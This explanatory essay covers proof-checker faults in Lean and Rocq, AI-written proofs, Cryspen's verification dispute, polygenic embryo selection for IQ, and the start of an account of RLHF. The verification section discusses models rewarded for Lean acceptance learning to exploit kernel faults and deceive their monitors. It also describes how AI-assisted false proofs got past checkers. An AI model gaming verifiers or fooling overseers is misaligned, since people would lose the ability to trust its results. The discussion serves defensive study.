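On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long proof to a short one that exposed a fault in the kernel, and reported the fault. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.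 They released a corrected version the same day.

Kumar doesn't seem to have expected anyone to believe the result for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay about such faults, calls the disproof a cheeky way to launch his company, which uses a rival checker with its own proof of correctness. The essay adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including the AI model Claude, could tell it was cheating.

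The fault was in how the kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. It set aside some parts that had no visible effect, so it never checked them. Lean normally checks those parts earlier, but a program can skip that check by sending a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that the logic behind Lean was sound.

Nanoda checked the parts that the kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old copy with an unrelated fault that nanoda's developers had just fixed. The part of his proof that the kernel skipped contained something that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

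A second proof checker protects much better against accidents than against an opponent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, an honest mistake will get past both about once in a million times. But someone who knows both faults can write a single proof that exploits them together, and both checkers will accept it every time.

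The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that then fails to start. De Moura replied, in effect, that the disproof needed two separate faults, and that the double check works if people keep both checkers up to date. The facts of the case favour de Moura, since a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Still, Lean's users could not have relied on a third checker, lean4lean, because its author had copied the faulty part of its design from the kernel.

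### More faults, and better checkers

The Collatz fault was one of several. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean's developers had fixed another fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). The notes for the August release, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them, including the fixes for the Hulin and Collatz faults, removed definite ways to prove a false statement. Two of the five faults could get past Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

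Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean, also had flaws in its checker. An AI-assisted search found seven separate ways to make the checker accept a false proof. Any one of them was enough to prove any statement, so fixing only six would have left Rocq open to the same abuse.

A Lean proof can also be wrong when the kernel has no fault. Some proofs save time by running compiled code and trusting the answer, so they rely on the compiler as well as the kernel. The security firm Trail of Bits found a text operation that gave a different result when compiled than under Lean's logical definition. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, whereas Anthropic's genuine Lean proof takes 13 million. The Lean team merged a fix for the more serious part of the problem about three hours after the report and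 dealt with the rest within five days. A careful reader could have caught the trick even before the fix, because Lean can list everything a proof assumes, and the list for this one included the compiler.

Lean's developers then tried to remove a whole class of faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four additional checkers and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it never accepts a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche needs about 30% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

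The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the argument is partly circular. This matters only if the correctness proof itself depends on a fault in the kernel. A more realistic worry is that con-leche is written in Lean, so a fault in Lean's compiler or in its runtime, the software that runs underneath every Lean program, could make it give the wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same procedure. A false proof would now have to get past two programs that depend on different compilers.

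### Checking 17 million lines in a day

On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, so verifying it depended on these checkers. The next day, Lean's community certified it as correct.

Eight days before the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, had set out tests for AI-written proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four of them. Number theorists and Lean experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that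 statement, not a similar one. Several checkers by different programmers also accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an exported file with no runnable code, so a malicious program hidden in the original could not interfere.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and nanoda took just under 28 minutes. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files, although five needed a higher limit on the number of steps. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they could not handle one kind of definition in it, but a newer con-leche could.

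This is strong evidence for Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people can accept a proof from an AI without trusting the AI or following its reasoning. The checking took a day, and after the summer's faults, the community knew where to look. The case was also unusually favourable, because the hypothesis takes two lines to state in Lean, mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century, and thousands of people had a reason to look for a mistake.

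Most AI proofs get less attention. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, nobody had yet systematically run the tests on them. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean helps, because if it made no difference, there would still be about a one in six chance that all three retracted papers lacked it.

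### A file compressor that passed 105 million tests

Unlike a theorem, a program has to run on a real machine and handle whatever input people give it. In 2026, a team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved much of it correct. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break the program. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to Claude, so that Claude would not assume the code was perfect and stop looking for faults. Claude ran 16 testing programs in parallel for about 19 hours, feeding the code 105,823,818 inputs, many deliberately malformed. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known weaknesses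 in older compression software.

The tests found no memory faults in the proved code. Memory faults, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data, have caused security holes in compression software for decades. Claude, still unaware that the code was verified, called it one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed.

The tests did find two problems elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, where a calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow and produce a tiny number, so the program would then try to put a large amount of data into a very small space. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it could affect any Lean program that handles data in this way, however thoroughly it has been verified.

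The other problem was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. It didn't check the file size an archive declared, so a tiny archive that declared an enormous size made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The theorem about compressing and decompressing would not have helped, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, and an attacker can send something else. That theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged.

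### The quarrel over Cryspen's libraries

Unlike the lean-zip test, a dispute about Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, was not friendly. It began in February 2026, when Nadim Kobeissi of the security firm Symbolic Software published a list of flaws in Cryspen's libraries. The latest version of his paper, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), describes thirteen flaws, nine of them in code that Cryspen had not proved. One of those nine caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Another could make a program reuse a number that is only safe to use once, which can let an attacker forge messages.

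Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that a proof covers only the parts somebody has verified, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts of libcrux, the main library in the dispute. He also pointed to HACL*, an earlier library he helped write, which Firefox and Linux use and which had several bugs in its nine years of use. Its developers found two in the specifications, but most were in the unproved code that connects the library to particular machines, and users found those. That code is 1,800 lines long, compared with about 135,000 lines generated from verified code, so roughly 1% of the code produced most of the bugs, which is good evidence for verification.

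Symbolic Software answered that it had found three mistakes in the supposedly verified part of libcrux. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a US encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. One formula in the standard divides and rounds to the nearest whole number, which a program can do by adding half the divisor before dividing. In the simplest case the divisor is 2, so the specification should have added 1. It added 1,664, the right number for a neighbouring formula that divides by 3,329, so it turned 0 into 832 instead of leaving it at 0. The second mistake was a missing step in the description of encryption.

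In both cases, the program was right but the specification was wrong. It would have been impossible to prove that they matched, and trying to do so should have exposed the problem. But Cryspen's build system accepted that section without checking it, and the company's documentation listed it as verified. The third mistake was a supporting statement that numbers between 0 and 4,095 would always fit into a single binary digit. It also went unchecked, because the automatic checks skipped slow proofs by default.

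Bhargavan's claim about the running code may still be correct, since none of the three mistakes made the program do the wrong thing. But Symbolic Software had good grounds for saying that Cryspen had told its users more than it had proved. The first two mistakes had been there since August 2024. Bhargavan acknowledged that the documentation needed to be more precise and said that Cryspen had begun revising it that week.

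The two sides also argued about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes and later adopted them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient. Both companies sell security work and had a commercial interest in the outcome. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) listed sixteen flaws across six projects. Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon's verified cryptography is more useful than the total. He found the same kinds of failure there, but Amazon and Cryspen differed greatly in how clearly they described what they had proved and whether they regularly ran the proofs.

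### Which failures would carry over to AI

The failures of 2026 fall into three groups. Cryspen's skipped proof belongs with the failures in the unproved parts around verified software, because a proof that nobody runs offers no more protection than a missing one.

| Kind of failure | Cases in 2026 | Equivalent in a proof about an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong specification | Two errors in Cryspen's description of ML-KEM | The rule leaves out a harm |
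| Unproved surroundings | lean-zip's archive reader, nine flaws in Cryspen's libraries, Cryspen's skipped proof | The AI does harm through software or people the proof doesn't cover |
| Faulty trusted base | The kernels of Lean and Rocq, Lean's compiler and runtime | The verifier approves an output it should reject |

Wrong specifications would be the hardest to fix. Symbolic Software could show that Cryspen's formula was wrong by comparing it with a published standard, but no such standard exists for a specification of "this AI will not cause serious harm".

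A verified AI system would also interact with things outside the proof, and there would be more of them. A compression program has a few places where data comes in and goes out, but an AI system that runs part of a business may deal with other software, employees and customers. Under guaranteed safe AI, engineers would have to model these or keep the AI away from them. The lean-zip test suggests that verifying part of such a system would still be worthwhile. Testers who knew which part was verified could also concentrate on the rest.

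Faults in the trusted base are easier to repair, and Lean's developers have shown they can repair them quickly. But much of their success depends on being able to recheck proofs later. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did no damage in the three days before Gopinathan traced the fault. If a verifier wrongly allowed an AI to send instructions to a power station, rechecking the proof three days later would not undo the effects of those instructions.

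AI companies could also make these faults more dangerous through training. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* warns that a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof is also rewarded when Lean accepts a false one. Over many attempts, training could therefore teach the model to look for faults, and a model that had learned to fool both the checker and the people monitoring it might be good at deceiving people elsewhere. There is no clear example of this yet. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to.

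Max and Thomas, as the essay's two writers call themselves, both expect some models to cheat, but they have bet $256 on whether the cheating will work. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof of an apparently important result passes Comparator and experienced Lean users take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Thomas, who writes and reviews software for Mathlib, thinks they would find it sooner. Any exploit of the kernel has to survive in an exported file that cannot run code, which experts can examine with as many tools as they like. A company that used Lean to approve an AI's actions in real time would have to find the flaw before the action went ahead, which is much harder than finding it within 48 hours.

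## Human intelligence amplification: smarter people on both sides

A proof checker can't detect whether a specification leaves out a harm, so someone has to think of the harm first. Supporters of human intelligence amplification doubt that anyone alive can think well enough about superintelligence to do this, so they want to make some people much better at it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes as tsvibt, has written much of the detailed work on both sides of the question. He works on amplification and thinks brain emulation research is too dangerous to support, but he has also listed many reasons why amplification itself might increase the risk from AI.

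### Why supporters want smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence will leave no room for trial and error, so they want researchers who can get a new theory right before testing it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity mainly by thinking, long before satellites carried clocks that showed its effects. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't.

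People with amplified intelligence would have ordinary human brains and emotions, so nobody would have to work out how to give them human values. They wouldn't need to become superintelligent, only clever enough to design a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the group's members are visibly altruistic to begin with, become smarter slowly and work in a well-designed institution. These conditions fit a hand-picked team of adults better than a generation of children, whose characters nobody can judge before birth.

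IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Benson-Tilsen defines strong amplification as a gain of 30 to 50 points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he sets a higher goal of producing many people seven standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 205 if any test could measure it. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance.

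### What embryo selection can do now

Companies already sell a mild form of amplification. A couple having IVF treatment often has several embryos to choose from. The company reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants that are linked to test results. The total is the embryo's polygenic score, and the parents can pick the embryo with the highest one. On average, compared with picking at random, they can expect:

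gain = expected best of n embryos × within-family accuracy of the score × spread among siblings

With five embryos, the best score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of the five. Within-family accuracy is the correlation between polygenic scores and IQs among children of the same parents. A perfect score would have an accuracy of 1, and 0.3 is a reasonable guess for a present-day one. Siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, less than the 15 points for the whole population, because siblings share their parents. The gain is therefore:

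1.16 × 0.3 × 10.6 = about 3.7 IQ points

More embryos help less and less, as the same formula shows for two levels of accuracy.

| Embryos | Gain at accuracy 0.3 | Gain at accuracy 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 15.5 |

Even at the higher accuracy, a couple would need billions of embryos to gain 30 points.

Published estimates are in the same range. A simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives about 6 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. For comparison, when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit for ten embryos at 9 points, assuming a polygenic score that captured everything common genetic variants can reveal.

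Nucleus Genomics, a company backed by Peter Thiel's investment fund, advertises a bigger number. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo is only about 7 points above the average one, which is the relevant comparison because parents could expect an average embryo without the service.

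Much depends on the scores' accuracy, which researchers dispute. A polygenic score can predict well across a population partly because it reflects family circumstances. Parents who carry the favourable variants may also own more books, for instance. Siblings share those books, so this part of the prediction doesn't help parents choose between embryos. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* attributes about half of the scores' predictive power to differences between families. A score that explains 12% of the variation among unrelated people has an accuracy of about 0.35. If half of the explained variation disappears among siblings, the accuracy falls to 0.24 and the best of five embryos gains 3 points.

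The makers of one commercial score report a much smaller loss, about 12% of its accuracy. They put its within-family accuracy at 0.36 on a short test and about 0.45 after correcting for that test's imprecision. They keep the scoring formula secret for business reasons, so outsiders cannot confirm those numbers.

Parents also consider things other than IQ. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight, covers why most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Herasight and its competitor Genomic Prediction also rank embryos by expected health, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes, and the healthiest embryo will often not have the highest predicted IQ.

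Gains this small would hardly affect AI research in either direction. If 1% of babies, otherwise typical, gained 5 IQ points, the number of people with IQs above 145 would rise by less than 2%. If the same babies gained 40 points, that number would nearly quadruple.

### A market with few rules

US law has done little to restrict these companies. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, a 2021 paper, describes how Genomic Prediction tested embryos for very low predicted IQ but declined to test for high IQ. The company's co-founder, Stephen Hsu, expected the public to demand tests for high IQ, and another company to offer them if his did not.

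Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* attacked Nucleus for promising "genetic optimization" of traits including intelligence for $5,999. The company was still selling intelligence predictions in December 2026, when CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) covered the ethical objections. Fechtel (2026) objects in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that such firms press parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a clinic may use it, and that the companies are under little obligation to reveal which studies they rely on.

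Companies are also funding the next step, which is changing an embryo's genes. The US government does not fund research on human embryos, and The New York Times (2026) reported in June that Nucleus would support the next stage of one scientist's work on editing embryos precisely. KTVU Fox 2's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025) describes another firm entering the field. So the technology is more likely to reach people who can pay for it than people chosen for their good character.

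### From 4 points to 50

Benson-Tilsen's main hope is reprogenetics, which *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) defines as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. Embryo selection is the simplest version. In a stronger version, scientists would grow cells in the laboratory that divide as eggs and sperm do, pick those with the best scores, combine them, and start again with the results. After several rounds, they would make an embryo from the final cells.

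By his calculation, this could raise the polygenic score by 10 standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months of work per family. With an accuracy of one-third, IQ would rise by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. He uses an accuracy measured across the population, and if half the explained variation disappears within families, the same procedure would add about 35 points, still far more than any clinic can offer.

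The calculation assumes that small genetic effects keep adding up well beyond the observed range. It also falls short of his goal of an IQ of 205, since a child of average parents who gained 50 points would have an IQ of 150. Reaching 205 would take exceptional parents, better scores or more rounds of selection.

Biologists also don't yet know how to turn such cells into a healthy baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes become active as the embryo develops, and cells grown in a dish may carry the wrong ones. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. Editing many genes at once is another possible route, but Anomaly says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that it may be "quite a few years away".

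Increasing intelligence may also have biological downsides. If a simple change made people smarter without any downsides, evolution would probably have produced it already. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of evolution's constraints no longer apply. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but matters little to someone with plenty of food.

Some people ask why supporters don't aim for smaller gains first. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* answers that the hard part is finding any method that truly raises general intelligence, and that whoever finds one can probably make it stronger.

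One clear advantage of reprogenetics over brain emulation is that it would teach an AI company very little about how to build a mind. A polygenic score shows which genomes tend to produce clever people, but it doesn't explain how their brains work, and neither would the complete list of variants. The danger comes from what the children do when they grow up.

### The argument that more brainpower helps

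Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is the reversal test, which he takes from Bostrom. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if people today had exactly the safest level of intelligence. If less intelligence would be worse and the present level is not the best, more would probably be better. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

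His second argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Similarly, an AI that does enormous damage should be easier to build than one that reliably helps. AI builders can also learn from repeated failures, whereas people trying to make AI safe have to succeed with the first dangerous AGI. Foresight matters most where experiments are impossible, so extra intelligence should help the careful side more.

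Third, smarter builders might see the danger for themselves, just as someone who easily grasps exponential growth will be frightened by the start of a pandemic sooner than other people. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, and though very clever people can still deceive themselves, Benson-Tilsen thinks this is harder when a threat feels concrete. AI researchers now sometimes dismiss critics as not understanding the technology. That would be harder if the critics were clearly smarter than the researchers and knew more about AI.

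He also expects that millions of geniuses working on cancer and ageing would weaken the main public argument for AGI, which is that it would solve such problems. He suspects that some gifted people are drawn to building AGI after unhappy or lonely childhoods, though his guess at how many ranges from 4% to 40%. If they had grown up around more children like themselves, they might prefer working with other people to building a machine that replaces them.

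The second argument is the most persuasive, but it shows only that alignment needs more ideas than capabilities do, not that clever people will supply them, or supply them first. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen himself notes, awkwardly for the third argument, that people have kept joining the big AI projects despite many public warnings about them.

### Which research would speed up most

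Benson-Tilsen's case against amplification starts by dividing AI research into two kinds. In large-scale engineering, which he calls "Red", researchers take ideas that already work and try them with far more computing power. In theoretical AGI research, which he calls "Blue", they look for new ideas. He admits the line between the two kinds is rough.

Governments can in principle regulate large-scale engineering fairly easily, because a big data centre needs chips and electricity and gives off heat. Theoretical research needs only conversation and ordinary computers, so officials would struggle to detect or even define it. Benson-Tilsen thinks large-scale engineering is more likely to set off a runaway advance at any given moment, while theoretical research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

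Amplification would help theoretical research most, because it needs difficult ideas that it doesn't yet have. Its solitary, technical puzzles also tend to attract very clever people. The engineering projects would gain less directly, but they have the money and prestige to recruit amplified people.

Intelligence amplification might help alignment research less than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can run an experiment, see whether the system improves, and combine the new trick with old ones. An alignment researcher often learns only that another approach cannot work, and the most important problems may not appear until AGI exists. Many people can do capabilities work in parallel, while alignment researchers must first learn what earlier researchers ruled out. Alignment also depends heavily on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which a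 higher IQ doesn't guarantee.

He concludes that alignment benefits mainly from a few extraordinarily intelligent people, whereas capabilities research can also use a larger number of fairly intelligent ones. As with emulation, partial success may therefore be the worst outcome. Gains of 15 or 20 IQ points could produce many more competent AI engineers but almost nobody able to solve a problem that had defeated people as capable as von Neumann.

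Other items on his list concern character and politics. Parents who use a controversial technology may be unusually willing to ignore warnings and pass that attitude on. Governments that defy international pressure over amplification might also defy limits on AI. A close-knit group of amplified people could all make the same mistake, and the rest of society might trust them too much to object. People could also become more capable without becoming wiser, which he compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

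Benson-Tilsen was looking for anything that might change his mind, so he does not believe every item as he states it. He says some of them give him pause.

### When a treaty loses the race

Extra intelligence may not speed up lawmaking. Campaigners have to explain the danger to millions of people, politicians have to accept that it is real, and governments have to negotiate. Most adults alive today will not be amplified and will do these things at the usual speed.

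As an example with invented numbers, suppose AGI is 20 years away, a solution to alignment is 30 years away, and an effective treaty against building AGI is 15 years away. Suppose also that amplification then doubles the speed of all research but not of diplomacy.

| | Years at present speed | Years with research twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | 20 | 10 |
| Alignment | 30 | 15 |
| Treaty | 15 | 15 |

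Without amplification, the treaty comes five years before AGI. With amplification, AGI comes sooner, so the treaty comes five years after it even though negotiations are no slower. Alignment is solved too late in both cases.

Speeding up alignment and capabilities equally cannot change which finishes first. It only changes when they finish relative to anything that isn't sped up. For alignment to finish first here, amplification would have to speed it up more than one and a half times as much as it speeds up capabilities. Alternatively, amplified people would have to bring about the treaty in less than ten years, perhaps by being unusually persuasive.

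The same numbers show a weakness in the reversal test. If research ran at half its present speed, AGI would take 40 years, and the treaty would arrive 25 years before it. Anyone who accepts these numbers has to answer yes to the test's first question, because making researchers less intelligent would make the world safer. Another weakness, which Benson-Tilsen notes, is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are. The present level of intelligence might therefore be safer than it looks, at least compared with a sudden change.

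It also matters a great deal whether the treaty or the amplified researchers come first. If the treaty is already in force after 15 years, alignment has 15 years of work left, and doubling the speed cuts that to seven and a half. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race before anyone relies on amplification. But a treaty that controlled only data centres would let theoretical research continue, which is the kind of research amplification would speed up most.

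### Better research on both sides

Byrnes, who defended mapping the brain's drives, expects people with amplified intelligence to do better research on both alignment and capabilities, which would leave humanity in roughly the same position as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if alignment is beyond people at the present level, giving them more time achieves little, while equal improvement on both sides can still make it solvable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary researchers would never solve alignment but would build AGI after 40 years of work, and that amplified researchers would need 20 years for AGI and 25 for alignment. A six-year pause would then be enough for the amplified researchers, but no pause would be long enough for the ordinary ones.

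Benson-Tilsen replies more generally that if society sets its cleverest people to work on something that could kill everyone, that is a central source of the danger, and fixing it will take brainpower too. This is reasonable over a century, but it doesn't help if the same people finish AGI before they fix society. He also doubts the sincerity of critics who see society this way but aren't trying to change it. That is unfair to someone like Byrnes, who can believe that clever people will work on both sides without thinking that society is especially perverse.

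Neither side has data on how much a gain in intelligence would speed up each kind of research. Byrnes's view is a sensible starting assumption. Anyone who departs from it needs a reason to think alignment will gain more, and Benson-Tilsen's two essays contain good reasons both for and against thinking so.

### What very able people work on now

There is little evidence, though the present behaviour of very intelligent people might give a hint. A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago, one could have said they had never thought about it. The commenter concluded that intelligence improves strategic judgement surprisingly little, so amplification could create new problems faster than it helped people choose which ones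 to solve.

Another reader's correction lowered the estimate of how many such people exist from about 11 million to 6 or 7 million, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Its main weakness is that almost nobody of any ability works on AI risk. If, to use invented numbers, 5,000 people do and one in ten of them has an IQ above 145, then people with IQs that high are more than 100 times as likely as everyone else to work on the problem. They are probably also much more likely to build AI, so what matters is how they divide between the two.

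The closest thing to a measurement is Arb Research's estimate that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five giant AI companies. The estimate is crude because many of the other employees sell products or run offices, and many safety researchers work elsewhere. Still, it suggests that amplified people who followed today's salaries and career paths would mostly not end up in alignment.

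Benson-Tilsen called the commenter's question a good one and tentatively answered that amplification would remain valuable, but that it would also be important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to give gifted children a healthy intellectual culture to grow up in. Under *New cause area*, another commenter proposed offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement, but admitted that it is hard to say who should define moral improvement. Nobody yet has a test for wisdom comparable to an IQ test, and without one geneticists cannot build a polygenic score for it.

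### Children conceived now will be too late for early AGI

A child conceived today will be born in 2027 and could start doing research between about 2047 and 2052. The memo on brain emulation predicts AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. If that is right, children conceived today will be too young to affect the outcome unless something delays AGI.

The stronger methods will take longer. In the discussion under his list of objections, Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might produce strong reprogenetics within five to ten years. The children would then have to grow up, so on that estimate the first of them would start doing research in the early 2050s at best. A more cautious commenter thought a lightly modified generation would first have to reach adulthood safely, and guessed that gains of even 20 or 30 IQ points were about 50 years away.

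Current funding is much smaller. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Benson-Tilsen's call for applications, describes a fund that planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to human enhancement and empowerment projects. At $4 million a year, the fund would take 50 years to spend $200 million.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people are too confident that AGI is near. He sees a substantial chance that it arrives within ten years and a substantial chance that it takes many decades. On that view, bringing amplification forward by ten years is worthwhile because AGI might arrive during the ten years gained. Suppose the chance of that is 10%, and that having amplified researchers in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The faster programme then reduces the overall risk by 2 points. If amplified people would instead raise the risk by 20 points, the programme adds 2 points. Both figures shrink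 towards zero if AGI is very likely to arrive before amplified researchers could contribute, even with the faster programme.

Some effects could come much sooner, because people respond to what they expect. Benson-Tilsen worries that AI developers might hurry to finish before amplified people could replace or stop them, and that a government might rush to build AGI if a rival was amplifying its population. A bitter public argument about genetic engineering could also use up the attention that an AI treaty needs. But amplification would give supporters of a treaty something to offer besides a ban. A commenter in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* hoped the prospect of many human geniuses would give people an alternative to AGI to look forward to, and another thought it would be a shame to win a pause and have no plan for using it.

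### Methods that would work on adults

A treatment for adults has more potential for both good and harm than embryo selection. It would remove the twenty-year wait. Adults can also consent, unlike embryos, and a safety organisation could offer the treatment to researchers whose work and character it already knew. An AI company could do the same for its own staff. If access is open to everyone, as Benson-Tilsen assumes, both sides would probably speed up within a few years of each other, perhaps before any treaty existed.

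None of the candidates is close to working.

| Method | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- |
| Editing genes in brain cells | Getting the editor into enough cells without damaging their DNA |
| Linking brain areas, or two brains, with electrodes | Electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Implants have under 10,000 connections, and a large effect would probably need over a million |
| Transplanting more than 100 million neurons | Risky surgery, and the new cells might not connect usefully |
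| Chemical signals that restore a childlike ability to learn | Some changes after childhood may be permanent, and reversing others could cause mental illness |

Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adult gene editing is a gain of 30 to 45 IQ points. He expects a much smaller gain from editing an adult than from editing an embryo, because many of the genes that shape intelligence have already had their effect by adulthood.

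Adult methods also bring back the main danger of emulation research. A company can choose embryos knowing only which genomes go with high IQs, but scientists would have to understand what limits an adult brain in order to improve it. In the grant announcement, Benson-Tilsen suggests studying what makes young brains good at learning and which bottlenecks hold back human thought. AI companies that wanted to copy the brain would be interested in the same questions. Benson-Tilsen would welcome a method faster than reprogenetics, but he doesn't see one that seems likely to work.

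## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a precedent

Estimates of how much a moonshot would speed up AI are mostly guesswork, because no moonshot has yet produced a result that AI companies depend on. Mainstream alignment research has produced such a result with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as a way to make AI systems do what people want and within a few years was helping to sell chatbots. Critics of emulation treat this kind of safety research as a warning about what would happen to partial brain emulations. Critics of incremental work cite it as proof that ordinary safety research also brings dangerous AI closer.

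### How the method works

Few people could write an exact rule for what makes an answer polite and useful, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses those preferences to train a model in three steps.

1. The AI writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score.
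3. The AI practises on new requests. The reward model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Developers usually fit the reward model's scores with this formula:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer A or B. If A leads by one point, 73% of people should prefer it, and if it leads by two points, 88% should. Since the reward model stands in for people in the last step, developers can train the AI on far more answers than anyone could read. They also subtract a penalty from the score if the AI drifts too far from how it wrote before, because it might otherwise find strange text that scores well but nobody would like.

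The reward model learns raters' mistakes as well as their preferences. If 60% of raters choose a convincing false answer over a true one, the reward model will learn to score the false answer about 0.4 points higher, and training will push the AI towards it.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

In 2017, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and several colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Most machine learning researchers Christiano had spoken to before then thought human judgement was too expensive to use for training AI. OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

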